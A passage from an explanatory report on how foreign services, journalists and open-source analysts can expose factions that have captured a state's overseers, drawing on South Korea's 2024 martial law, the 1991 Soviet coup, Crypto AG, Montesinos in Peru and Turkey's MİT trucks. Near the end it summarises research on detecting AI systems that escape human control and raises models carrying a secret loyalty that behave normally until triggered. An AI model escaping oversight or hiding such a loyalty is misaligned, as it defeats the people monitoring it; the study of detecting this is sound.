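In a separate trial, the Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison on 19 February 2026 for leading an insurrection through his declaration of martial law, and gave Kim Yong-hyun 30 years. Yoon has appealed, arguing that he used his presidential powers lawfully, while prosecutors want the death penalty. The High Court plans to rule on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*, which cites the Korea Herald. If the High Court accepts the drone court's view that the discussions began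 around September, the insurrection will look more carefully planned.

On 19 November 2026, in the case of Yoon's prime minister, Han Duck-soo, the Supreme Court said that the martial law declaration was itself unconstitutional and illegal, but it sent part of Han's conviction back for reconsideration. Segye Ilbo's *대법원 “비상계엄은 내란” 인정했지만… “국헌문란 인식했냐” 따라 유·무죄 갈라* explains that prosecutors must prove that each defendant meant to subvert the constitutional order, or at least accepted that result.

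On 30 October a lower court acquitted eight senior officers, including the one who had sent the 115 counterintelligence personnel, ruling that they had followed orders without clearly knowing that martial law was unconstitutional. Park finds this hard to believe, since they had heard Yoon announce that he would wipe out "anti-state forces". If the court is right, even senior officers could take part in an insurrection without recognising it, so drone crews and clerks cannot be relied on to raise the alarm about a much less visible operation.

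Investigators uncovered the drone operation's purpose only after martial law had failed. If it had succeeded, the Defense Counterintelligence Command would have set up and run the joint investigation headquarters, which directs inquiries under martial law. Almost no investigator could then have obtained Yeo's notes.

### Breaking up the command

The defence ministry closed the Defense Counterintelligence Command on 31 July 2026 and divided its work among three bodies. A new Defense Counterintelligence Headquarters looks for spies and protects military technology. A separate security group took over inspections and inquiries into security breaches, and the ministry's existing investigation headquarters took over criminal cases (The Korea Times, *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters*, 2026). The ministry ended the collection of gossip about officers.

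The government had tried a similar reform in 2018, when it dissolved the Defense Security Command after learning that officers there had drafted a martial law plan the previous year. The organisation that Yeo later led replaced it. Ahn Gyu-back, the present defence minister, said in June 2026 that failed reforms had shown the danger of relying on temporary personnel changes. The ministry promised to exclude anyone involved in martial law from the new headquarters, though its first chief, Pyeon Mu-sam, was the last commander of the old organisation, according to Asia Today's *방첩본부 등 3개조직 창설… “과오 털고 개혁*.

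The new headquarters will have an internal inspector recruited from outside, and a committee of civilian experts will monitor its work. According to Oh in *국군방첩사령부, 12·3 내란 1년 6개월 만에 해체*, the ministry will also report regularly to parliament on the rules for counterintelligence activities.

Splitting the command prevents a future commander from controlling spy-hunting, security inspections and criminal investigations at once, as Yeo did. But all three bodies still belong to the defence ministry. The civilian committee answers directly to the minister, and in 2024 the minister was running the operation. The investigation headquarters can now investigate insurrection, but in December 2024 one of its own senior officers assigned 100 investigators to the team that was to arrest politicians.

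## Foreign intelligence as a substitute

A faction that controls its own country's counterintelligence service does not control other countries' spies, who may see what the captured service hides. But a foreign service can replace a captured one only under four conditions.

1. It collects on the right target. Spies who watch a country's missiles and trade policy may learn nothing about a clique of its generals.
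2. It tells the faction from the government. Otherwise it will report a secret programme as official policy.
3. It chooses to speak. Domestic law usually tells an agency what it must report and to whom, but a foreign service owes another country's parliament nothing.
4. It reaches someone outside the faction who can act.

In June 1991 the United States came close to meeting all four conditions in the Soviet Union, but the coup it warned about still took place.

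### The warning to Gorbachev

The coup began on 18 August 1991. Plotters led by Vladimir Kryuchkov, chairman of the KGB, and Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and announced that he was ill. *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later* (Savranskaya, 2011) recounts that they wanted to stop the signing of a treaty that would have decentralised the Soviet Union. The plotters already commanded the army and the secret police, so, like Yoon's group in South Korea, they had little to build and needed to hide only how they planned to use those forces.

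Two months earlier, on 20 June, Moscow's mayor, Gavriil Popov, had visited the American ambassador, Jack Matlock. Matlock describes the visit in Carnegie Council's *Ambassador Jack Matlock on the 1991 Soviet Coup Attempt* (2011). The two men talked aloud about city politics in case the room was bugged, while passing notes in Russian. Popov wrote that a coup against Gorbachev could come at any time, and that he had to get word to Boris Yeltsin, Russia's newly elected president, who was in Washington. Matlock asked in writing who was behind it, and Popov wrote down the names of Kryuchkov, Yazov, the prime minister, Valentin Pavlov, and the chairman of parliament, Anatoly Lukyanov. Popov then tore up the notes and took the pieces with him.

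Popov says much the same in Carnegie Council's *Interview with Gavriil Popov, First Democratically Elected Mayor of Moscow* (2011). He had known about the preparations for months through his own contacts, and went to the embassy when he thought the plotters would strike within days. So the Americans learned the names because a Soviet politician with no safe telephone line to Washington brought them to the ambassador, not by spying.

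Matlock cabled the message to Washington, where Yeltsin read it and advised the Americans to warn Gorbachev. Matlock agreed but asked to leave out the names. He could not confirm them, and he thought it would look like an outrageous provocation for an American ambassador to accuse the heads of the Soviet Union's security service, army, government and parliament. That evening he told Gorbachev only that the United States had information that was "more than a rumor".

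Gorbachev laughed and said something to his aide about naive Americans. Then he turned serious, thanked Matlock and said he had things well in hand. Matlock suspected he was thinking of something else. Gorbachev had probably matched a vague warning to trouble he already knew about. On the Monday of that week Pavlov had asked parliament for some of the president's powers, and the newspapers had reported the request by Wednesday. On Friday Gorbachev had it voted down.

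President George Bush telephoned Gorbachev that same Friday, 21 June, and they spoke for about 40 minutes (Fitzwater, 1991, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Telephone Conversation*). Bush let slip, on a line the KGB maintained, that the information had come from Popov, and an aide rang Matlock to admit the mistake. At a reception a few weeks later, Gorbachev wagged his finger at Popov and asked why he was telling the Americans fairy tales. Kryuchkov presumably knew by then that Popov had talked, but Gorbachev still did not know whom Popov had accused.

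Gorbachev's aides remembered the call differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Warned Him About Coup Plot, Gorbachev Says* (1991) reports that they said Bush sketched a possible scenario and gave some names and details. They may have been thinking of Popov's name, the only one Matlock agrees Bush gave. The White House was not sure that the June warning concerned the same plot.

### Why the warning changed so little

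Gorbachev explained that he had thought only "a paranoiac, a madman" would attempt a coup. He had also dismissed more forceful warnings from some of his closest advisers, so the foreign origin of this warning can't have been the only reason he dismissed it.

Leaving out the names did more damage than Matlock could easily have foreseen, because they were the only part of Popov's message that distinguished a faction from the general discontent in Moscow, which Gorbachev already knew about. Matlock's caution was reasonable. Twenty years later, in a letter published by the Gorbachev Foundation (2011), he was convinced that Kryuchkov had led a conspiracy with Yazov and Pavlov, but still wrote only that Lukyanov was "probably" involved. Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, had all four names from June onwards, as Matlock wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2011).

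Even with the names, Gorbachev would have had trouble checking them. *Don't Worry, Everything's Fine* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) observed that the KGB, which should have investigated, was telling him nothing. The agency may also have been listening to him. Gorbachev believed that, shortly before the treaty was due to be signed, somebody had bugged a discussion about which senior officials to replace, and that the people who read the transcript saw they would be among them. He could have dismissed Kryuchkov without proof, but that would have meant taking an American's word over that of Kryuchkov, Yazov and Pavlov, all of whom he had appointed himself.

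American analysts had a broader picture but could not say when a coup would come. Los Angeles Times' *Files Show CIA Warned of Soviet Decline* (1995) describes declassified papers in which the CIA warned of a likely coup attempt four months before it happened. Washington shared this kind of work with very few people. That April, Gompert (1991), in *The Gorbachev Succession*, asked the CIA for a study of who might follow Gorbachev, limited the report to four readers on or near the National Security Council staff, and asked the agency to keep its existence quiet. One of the four was Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, who, according to The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated*, did not recall any warning precise enough to act on. The article defends the CIA on the grounds that analysts can describe the conditions for a coup but can rarely predict the day.

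Matlock gave another reason for reticence in an RFE/RL interview, *Russia* (2006). He said that if the US government had begun predicting a coup, even in secret reports, the prediction would have leaked and made things worse. A superpower that predicts a coup in a rival country may look as if it wants one, a risk that a domestic service doesn't face when it warns its own president.

Popov later thought Bush's blunder had helped. He told Matlock that Kryuchkov must have realised he had a leak and stopped his preparations, which would explain why the August coup was so badly organised. This is possible, but Bush had exposed Popov, who therefore had reason to want to believe it. The treaty signing set for 20 August forced the plotters' timing, and the coup failed partly because soldiers would not carry it out. *Night of the Living Coup*, Hanyok's history note for the NSA, describes commanders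 who refused orders to storm the Russian parliament because they did not want to fire on their own citizens.

Popov has also said that the warning made it impossible for Gorbachev to support the plot, which assumes that he might have. Amy Knight, a historian of the KGB, went further and called Gorbachev's isolation in Crimea a myth. Matlock dismissed that as "unfounded suspicion" in their exchange in the New York Review of Books, and the diary of Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev, who was with him in Crimea, supports Matlock. But an outsider who warns a head of state has to determine beforehand whether that leader supports the plot. In Seoul in 2024, the equivalent warning would have gone to President Yoon, who declared martial law himself.

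American intelligence was more useful once the coup had started. The investigative journalist Seymour Hersh reported, according to a summary in The Independent, that the NSA could read conversations between Kryuchkov and Yazov on a supposedly secure landline, and that Bush ordered officials to pass the contents to Yeltsin. By then the plotters had announced themselves, and Yeltsin was plainly not one of them. The NSA still objected strongly, because Moscow would learn that the Americans had broken its most secure communications.

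### Crypto AG and the silence about Condor

An intelligence service that has broken a code usually wants to keep reading the messages, whatever they contain. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. They had many of the machines built so that their codebreakers could read the traffic. More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG machines. At times in the 1980s, according to the Washington Post, the machines accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The Post and the German broadcaster ZDF exposed the arrangement in February 2020, drawing on the two services' internal histories.

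The customers included several of South America's military governments. In November 1975 the security services of Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay agreed in Santiago to hunt political opponents across one another's borders, a scheme they called Operation Condor. Brazil joined in 1976. The members traded intelligence on exiles, seized them and killed some, and encrypted their shared communications with Crypto machines. The CIA and the BND could therefore have read much of what the Condor services told each other. Neither agency has published the decrypted messages, so it is still unclear how much they read and how quickly.

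Declassified American records show that the US government knew by the summer of 1976, apparently in large part from informants, that Condor's members were planning assassinations abroad. On 23 August, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told his ambassadors to raise American concerns with the governments involved. The ambassador in Chile feared that its ruler, General Augusto Pinochet, would take this as an insult. On 16 September, Kissinger ordered his officials to take no further action. Five days later, agents of DINA, Chile's secret police, blew up a car in Washington, killing Orlando Letelier, an exiled former foreign minister, and his American colleague Ronni Moffitt.

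The need to protect the Crypto AG operation may explain why the BND and the CIA said nothing for decades, since a public accusation might have led Condor's members to change their machines. It explains Kissinger's decision less well, because he already had a message that his ambassadors could deliver without mentioning any intercept. The United States also regarded these governments as allies against communism and did not want to offend them. The published papers do not show how much each motive contributed to the silence.

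If the message was meant to inform anyone, it would in any case have gone to the wrong people, because Condor was the policy of military governments rather than of a faction hiding from them. A protest might have frightened Pinochet into calling off an operation, but he already knew about Condor. The exiles needed the information, as did police forces and legislators in the countries where they lived.

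### Allies depend on the captured service

An ally has the best access to a country's armed forces, through bases, joint exercises and shared intelligence, but it also has the most to lose by accusing the people who grant that access. American estimates of Brazil's parallel nuclear programme stayed secret until 2011, while Brazilian congressmen tried to investigate it themselves.

Intelligence agencies learn much of what they know about a friendly country's army through liaison, the routine exchange of information with that country's own agencies. The liaison partner is often the agency a faction would want to capture. In a report to Congress in 2000, the CIA described its dealings with Manuel Contreras, the head of DINA, whom it had once paid. In October 1976, the month after Letelier's murder, the CIA asked him about Condor, and in doing so revealed what it suspected. Contreras confirmed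 that Condor existed but falsely claimed that it only shared intelligence and had no part in killings. A Chilean court later convicted him of ordering Letelier's assassination.

Liaison also limits what the recipients of a warning can do with it. By long custom, a service that receives intelligence from a partner may not pass it on without the partner's consent. An honest officer who learns about a faction from a foreign colleague may therefore be unable to show the evidence to a judge or a parliamentary committee. The custom can even prevent a service from telling its own ministers. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that American intelligence was behind Crypto AG, but that the government did not learn this until 2019.

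Governments spy on their allies, and the risk of embarrassment limits them more than the law does. The Post's account of Crypto AG describes West German officials who were uneasy that the Americans were so ready to read friendly countries' messages. In April 2023, leaked Pentagon documents indicated that the United States had listened to Yoon's national security aides discussing ammunition for Ukraine, which caused a row in Seoul. We don't know whether the Americans were more careful in Seoul afterwards. But in 2024 the president's National Security Office did not get the usual reports on the drone flights, so an eavesdropper in that office might have heard very little about them.

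### Adversaries are free to speak but hard to believe

A hostile government watches its rival's army closely and loses nothing by embarrassing the rival's leaders. But it would often like to turn a president against his generals whether or not they are plotting, so its accusation is weak evidence of a plot.

Suppose that the chance of a real plot is 5 percent. A hostile neighbour would allege one 90 percent of the time if it existed and 60 percent of the time if it did not. An ally would speak up in half of real cases and in only 2 percent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a plot after an accusation from each is:

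P(plot | hostile accusation) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7%

P(plot | ally's warning) = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 57%

The numbers are invented, but they show why South Koreans could reasonably give little weight to Pyongyang's announcement about the drones. They also show that an ally wastes an opportunity by keeping quiet, because its warning would change people's beliefs much more than Pyongyang's would.

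Recipients of foreign intelligence can discount it too heavily. In the spring of 1941, Winston Churchill warned Joseph Stalin that German troops were preparing to invade. Stalin mistrusted British motives and ignored the warning. He also rejected reports from his own embassy in Berlin and from a Soviet spy who gave the exact date of the invasion.

Intelligence from an adversary is more useful when others can check it. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The Americans had no reason to trust Moscow on the subject, but they could check this claim with their own satellites, as they could not have checked Popov's four names. They found the site, and South Africa abandoned the preparations under Western pressure.

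### How the four cases compare

The table applies the four conditions to what foreign governments did about the buildups in Weimar Germany, Brazil, the United States and South Korea.

| Case | Collected on the right target | Told faction from government | Chose to speak | Reached someone outside the faction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weimar Germany | Inspectors did; British and French intelligence may have missed the navy's secret fund | Unclear, and by 1928 the government had adopted the programme | On arms violations, but apparently not on the navy's fund | Berlin, where ministers increasingly knew already |
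| Brazil | Yes, in detail | Largely; US analysts separated the military's ambitions from the president's decisions | No | No |
| United States | Yes; Saudi Arabia was paying, and Nicaragua was under attack | No sign of it; Nicaragua blamed Washington as a whole | Nicaragua did, loudly | Yes, after it captured a crewman |
| South Korea | North Korea saw the drones; what the US knew is unclear | No; the North blamed the South as a whole | North Korea did | The public heard, but few had reason to trust it |

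Foreigners noticed signs of a programme in all four countries, but they had much more difficulty working out whose it was. The US government was the most successful at identifying who was responsible, in the case of Brazil, but it did not share its conclusions.

### What AI does to human sources

A satellite can photograph an airfield, but finding out which ministers are in a plot takes a human source like Popov. Mulligan (2026) argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal, that AI will make such sources more valuable. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer writing in a personal capacity, is arguing for what spies should do rather than studying what they are doing.

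His main argument is that AI will make satellite imagery, intercepts and their analysis cheap enough for almost any country to use well, so they will give nobody much of an advantage. He expects the remaining advantage to come from information that only people can supply, such as the intentions of foreign leaders or the contents of computers with no outside connection. He also expects governments to hide real messages among fakes. In his example, a country makes ten AI-generated calls for every genuine one of intelligence value. An eavesdropper could record all of them and be worse informed than before, but a human source might know which calls were real.

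This argument is partly persuasive for a foreign service trying to distinguish a faction from a government, because outsiders lacked information about intentions in Brazil and South Korea. But a faction that controls a signals agency would also be well placed to fake calls, including ones that make an honest minister sound like a conspirator.

AI makes human sources harder to use, though. Mulligan describes cameras that recognise faces, software that reads lips and small drones that could follow a suspected spy around the clock. Popov and Matlock avoided the microphones by writing notes with pencil and paper, but a hidden camera would have recorded what they wrote. A captured counterintelligence service would own this equipment and could use it to watch the few people who know about the buildup.

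Informants may also be less believable. Mulligan warns that someone with a plausible job title could use a language model to invent a career, colleagues and a steady supply of secrets. Embassies already have trouble with walk-ins, people who arrive unannounced to offer information, because most of them are deranged, lying or planted by the other side. He suggests letting an AI system handle the first meeting, which would protect case officers. But a frightened informant with one chance to report a coup may not want to explain it to a machine, and a filter trained on ordinary fabricators might well reject a story as unlikely as Popov's.

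Mulligan concedes that his argument weakens as fewer humans have access to the information, but replies that each remaining source could become more valuable even as the number of sources falls. A foreign service might accept having fewer, more valuable sources, since it can wait years for one well-placed agent, but the government under threat needs somebody to come forward before the faction acts.

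## Journalists and open-source analysts as substitutes

Journalists want to publish their findings, while foreign intelligence services often keep theirs secret. The press can therefore still expose a faction that has captured its official overseers. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed most of the press. He demanded receipts and filmed himself handing over the money. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what he paid different people.

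Montesinos controlled promotions in the regular army, so he had no need to build a secret one. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates as cadets. His agency's secret budget had grown more than fiftyfold in ten years without congressional oversight. The interior ministry and the armed forces also gave him roughly $750,000 a month in unrecorded cash.

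### What Montesinos paid

| Who took the bribes | Typical monthly payment | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 |
| Owners of the three largest television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | More than $3 million for all channels |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no figures for 26 of those who reportedly took bribes.

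"How to Subvert Democracy: Montesinos in Peru" argues that television was the check Montesinos feared most and paid the most to control. One reason it was so expensive is that he had to buy every widely watched channel, because a single one that refused could broadcast what the others suppressed. He needed only some of the politicians and judges. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority, and Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change sides and five more to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. On the Supreme Court, three of the five judges were enough.

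The second reason is that television lets people know what other people know. Someone who reads about a crime in a small newspaper may be angry but stay home, since a lone protester achieves nothing. If everyone has seen it on the evening news, each viewer can expect others to protest too.

The one channel Montesinos left alone was Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to El Comercio, a respected newspaper whose owners probably would not have sold. On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman showed reporters a video of Montesinos paying $15,000 to another congressman, Alberto Kouri, to join the government's side. Montesinos told the television owners to play it down, but Channel N showed it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The other channels then broadcast it too, and Fujimori fled to Japan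 and resigned by fax.

### Is the price a good measure?

A bribe shows the minimum that controlling a check on his power was worth to Montesinos, assuming he didn't knowingly overpay, but not the maximum. Suppose that controlling Congress and controlling television were each worth $5 million a month to him. He needed ten votes and had 69 possible sellers, so he could turn away anyone who asked too much, but each television owner could hold out for a share of the $5 million. Television would then have cost far more than Congress, even though the two were equally valuable to him. The prices suggest that he could replace a single judge more easily than a single channel, but we can't infer from them whether television as a whole was a stronger check than Congress as a whole.

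The owners were also richer than the judges, so a few thousand dollars would not have tempted them, although McMillan and Zoido point out that the channels were deeply in debt. Montesinos's schedule is better evidence for their view. He said he met the television owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news. One of his generals told a meeting, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything."

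The size of the bribes Montesinos paid reflects what he feared, and he misjudged the danger. He said he did not care about El Comercio because it printed only 80,000 copies. Watchdogs that refused bribes do not appear in his accounts, and one of them helped bring him down.

The evidence of bribery came from Montesinos's bookkeeper, who took the tape from Montesinos's office, rather than from television journalists. By airing it, Channel N made people believe what many had long suspected. Montesinos could hardly deny a film of himself counting out the cash. He had been able to deny similar accusations in independent newspapers, as the White House denied the 1985 press reports about Oliver North.

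Good evidence and wide publicity may not be enough. In Ukraine, also in 2000, an opposition politician released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass his opponents. Thousands protested, but Kuchma waited them out. Fujimori was weaker because the economy was doing badly and many Peruvians thought he had rigged the election he had just won.

### Turkey's intelligence trucks

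On 1 January 2014, Turkish gendarmes (soldiers who police the countryside) stopped a truck near the Syrian border after a tip-off that it was carrying weapons. Officers of the National Intelligence Organisation (MİT) were escorting it, and officials prevented a search. On 19 January, gendarmes acting for a prosecutor stopped three more trucks near Adana and opened them while MİT officers protested. The provincial governor intervened to let the trucks go. The government said the trucks were taking aid to Turkmens in Syria and that their contents were a state secret.

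On 29 May 2015, nine days before a general election, the opposition daily Cumhuriyet published footage of the search showing mortar shells under boxes of medicine. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had been prime minister when the gendarmes stopped the trucks, said the paper's editor, Can Dündar, would "pay a heavy price". In November a court jailed Dündar and his Ankara bureau chief, Erdem Gül, to await trial. Three months later the Constitutional Court ruled that their detention had violated their rights, and they were released. In May 2016 a criminal court sentenced both men to at least five years for revealing state secrets. As with the Weltbühne trial in Germany, the prosecution made the story more credible.

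Dündar moved to Germany, and in December 2020 a Turkish court sentenced him in his absence to more than 27 years in prison. Enis Berberoğlu, an opposition member of parliament, went to prison for giving the footage to the newspaper. The prosecutors and gendarmerie officers behind the search received long sentences in 2019.

The government said the search was itself the work of a faction, the followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen. The claim had some basis. Gülen's movement had many supporters in the police and the judiciary, and it had recently fallen out with Erdoğan, its former ally. In December 2013, a few weeks before the trucks were stopped, prosecutors had opened a corruption investigation that reached the families of several ministers. Gülenists would have had good reason to embarrass MİT, whose chief was close to Erdoğan.

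But the searchers' motives do not change what was in the trucks. Erdoğan himself asked in November 2015 what difference it would have made if they had contained weapons. It may be true both that the government was secretly sending arms to Syria and that its rivals exposed the shipments to bring it down. Cumhuriyet's footage was good evidence of the arms shipments but could not settle why the rivals exposed them. It also didn't show who was going to receive the shells. The government's critics said jihadists, while the government continued to say the trucks were bound for Turkmens.

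The government made another search much less likely. A law of April 2014 requires prosecutors to inform MİT of any complaint they receive about it, and to drop the matter if MİT replies that it concerns the agency's duties. The same law set prison terms of up to nine years for publishing leaked MİT documents. Cumhuriyet had depended on gendarmes who opened the trucks and filmed what they saw, and after 2014 few would have been willing or able to do the same.

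### Missile silos in the Chinese desert

Open-source analysts can sometimes detect a military buildup without an insider's help. When China built missile silos at a training area near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia, it covered them with large domes during construction. In 2021 Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with Jeffrey Lewis at the Middlebury Institute in California, looked for new silos by searching the deserts of northern China for similar domes. He used satellite images from Planet Labs, an American company that photographs most of the Earth's land every day. Near Yumen, in Gansu province, he found 119 construction sites in a grid, about three kilometres apart.

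The Washington Post reported the discovery of the first silo field on 30 June 2021. In July, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists described a second field, near Hami in Xinjiang. A researcher at a US Air Force institute reported a third in August. Analysts later counted about 320 silos in the three fields, compared with the roughly 20 that China had relied on for decades.

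The analysts had to rule out innocent explanations. Some Chinese commentators said the Yumen site was a wind farm, and turbines do stand in regular rows in that part of China. But the domes matched those over known silos, and the analysts could see cable trenches and what looked like underground control centres. After the second discovery, US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, said that "the public has discovered what we have been saying all along". American intelligence had presumably seen the fields first, but outsiders now had pictures they could check for themselves.

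Planet's images could not show how many silos held missiles, or whether the missiles and silos worked. China might have left many silos empty to make an enemy waste warheads. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that American intelligence believed some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel, and that some silo lids did not open properly.

Silo fields are also especially easy to find in satellite images because they are enormous, stay in one place, take more than a year to build and resemble sites analysts have seen before. If a faction stored attack drones in a rented warehouse, Eveleth would have nothing distinctive to look for in the images.

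### Bellingcat and the Russian data market

In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with the nerve agent Novichok and fell ill on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow. Bellingcat's *Hunting the Hunters* (2020) describes how the investigative group, which works mainly from open and leaked material, identified officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, who had been following him.

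Bellingcat began with telephone records for two executives of a firm that it had linked to nerve agents. In early July, several weeks before Navalny was poisoned, both had an unusual number of contacts with FSB numbers. Bellingcat then searched airline passenger lists. It guessed that anyone following Navalny would avoid his flights, so it looked for people who had travelled to Novosibirsk on the same day as him or the day before, and who had tickets from Tomsk to Moscow around the time he left. One passenger, "Aleksey Frolov", fitted this pattern but never boarded the flight home. His return ticket had been booked together with tickets for two other men.

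One of the two, Vladimir Panyaev, was travelling under his real name. On GetContact, an app that pools its users' address books, someone had saved his number as "FSB Vladimir Alexandrovich Panyaev". His travel had matched Navalny's on trips going back to 2017.

Frolov had no taxpayer number, car or registered home, so the investigators suspected a false identity. Aleksey Alexandrov, who had also travelled with Panyaev, was exactly one year younger than Frolov claimed to be, and his wife's maiden name was Frolova. Alexandrov's phone had connected to masts near Navalny's hotels in Novosibirsk and Tomsk. One of the numbers he had called belonged to a man who had registered his car at an FSB special operations centre. A leaked vehicle database listed 190 other people at the same address.

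Bellingcat says that a few hundred euros will buy months of an officer's phone records in Russia, where badly paid employees of banks, phone companies and the police sell them. In Meduza's *It's always a choice* (2020), Christo Grozev, who led the investigation, says that GetContact or another leaked database identifies about 70 percent of the numbers that seem to belong to agents.

Data sellers can make mistakes, and a security service could plant false records. The Nation Thailand's *Bellingcat breaks stories that newsrooms envy* reports that The Insider, a Russian investigative site that works with Bellingcat, had to amend a story because a woman it described as a French citizen may only have had a home in France. Bellingcat tries to guard against planted data by comparing new records with databases it obtained years before anyone had a reason to change them.

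In DW's *Bellingcat on Navalny*, Grozev suggested why the FSB had not deleted the records. The unit was small and so secret that its own colleagues probably did not know about it, which made it hard to ask other agencies to remove its members' data. A faction that hides from most of its own state would have the same difficulty. To have the traffic police delete a colonel's parking records, for example, it would have to give them a reason, and any reason would reveal some information. But a faction that controls a whole intelligence service could probably send the request through the ordinary procedure for protecting undercover officers.

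The method also depends on a corrupt state with careless spies. Bellingcat doubts that anyone could get this kind of leaked personal data in Germany or Canada. Grozev was unsure that the method would keep working even in Russia, which made trading in such data a serious crime in 2024.

Even excellent travel and phone records show only who went where and who called whom. A week after Bellingcat published its findings, Navalny released a recording of a call in which he posed as an official and got Konstantin Kudryavtsev, one of the team, to talk about cleaning poison from Navalny's underpants. The FSB called the recording a forgery. If it was genuine, as most people outside the Russian government think, Bellingcat had found Kudryavtsev using databases, but investigators learned what he had done only when he described it himself.

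### Purpose, loyalty and software

Cumhuriyet's footage, the silo pictures, Bellingcat's phone records and Folha's report on the shaft at Cachimbo all left questions about the purpose of the activity they documented. In 2024, an open-source analyst might have traced the South Korean drones to a military unit without learning that the president wanted an excuse for martial law.

Loyalty inside a chain of command is also hard to see from outside. Analysts can look for signs of it in promotions, family ties and school records. For example, a researcher with old cadet lists could have noticed how many of Montesinos's classmates were running Peru's armed forces. That would have been a good lead, although officers of the same age often reach the top together. It would not have shown which generals would obey an illegal order, and the generals themselves may not have known.

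Software changes give journalists and analysts even less to photograph. Two drones of the same model look identical even if the general staff controls one and a private group controls the other. A faction could change who controls a thousand drones with a software update, without importing parts or moving soldiers.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined the related problem of how open-source methods might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 kinds of trace. Outsiders can already collect some of these, including procurement records, public code and conversations that users post online. But many of the most informative traces are unavailable to them, such as telemetry (the data that a running model sends to its operator) and logs of requests between programs. The researchers thought the most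 reliable place to watch was traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models.

That suggestion would help less with a military force, which would probably run its AI on its own computers. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see less as systems move onto local machines, and that nobody has tested their methods against a confirmed incident. They were also looking for AI systems that misbehave, but a model with a secret loyalty might do its normal job perfectly until the faction needed it.

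### American power over satellite companies

Planet, whose images revealed the silos, is an American company with government customers. Since 1992 every commercial satellite operator based in the United States has needed a federal licence. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) explains that these licences let the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as "shutter control". The constitutional protection of the press is little help against such an order, because it goes to a satellite company rather than a newspaper. Rules from 2020 require any restriction to cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary.

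As of May 2026 the government had never formally used this power, but it had achieved the same result by other means. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution.

In March 2025, after President Donald Trump paused aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with it, the United States suspended Ukrainian accounts on a platform that provided unclassified commercial satellite images. The U.S. government had paid for the images, so it could cut off Ukraine's access without ordering any satellite company to do so. It restored access within days, but Ukrainian users had learned that they could lose even unclassified images because of a political dispute.

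Foreign governments can ask for restrictions too. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory so that Russia could not exploit them. A defence minister who was hiding a force from his own parliament could give the same kind of reason, and a satellite company would have trouble telling his request from a legitimate one.

The restrictions during the 2026 war with Iran were much broader. In the first days after the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, American news organisations used commercial satellite images to report damage to US bases and to show that the United States had probably bombed a school, killing 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed this. On 6 March Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. It soon extended the delay to two weeks and added Iran.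 Planet and its main American competitor, Vantor, said that no government had ordered these limits, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

On 4 April Planet told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images dating back to 9 March. This time it said that the US government had asked all providers to do so voluntarily. Vantor said that nobody had contacted it, but it already had its own restrictions in parts of the region, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*.

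Planet said it wanted to stop Iran from using its pictures to attack American and allied forces. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve that problem and that embarrassment probably explained the indefinite hold. He may be right about the motive, but there is a military case for a longer delay, because Iran could use month-old pictures to learn which of its missiles had hit a base and which buildings were still standing. That case is weaker if Iran already has good pictures, and it does have satellite images of its own.

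The length of a delay in releasing satellite imagery matters a great deal to someone looking for a secret buildup. A two-week delay would hardly have hindered Eveleth, since the Yumen silos took many months to build, but an indefinite hold on imagery of Gansu would have stopped him. Even two weeks is too long when a plot moves quickly, since Yoon's martial law lasted only about six hours.

Planet reopened part of its archive in the summer. It gave the BBC about 250,000 images of some 800 places in Iran, taken between early March and the end of June, according to a report carried by Segye Ilbo. Images of Iraq, Lebanon, Israel, Gaza and most of the rest of the region remained restricted.

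The government got these results without an order that anyone could challenge in court. Planet had a commercial incentive to cooperate, because defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of its business. A faction in control of the American executive could make the same kind of request, and Planet's customers could not easily find out whether the danger was real.

### Can foreign suppliers fill the gap?

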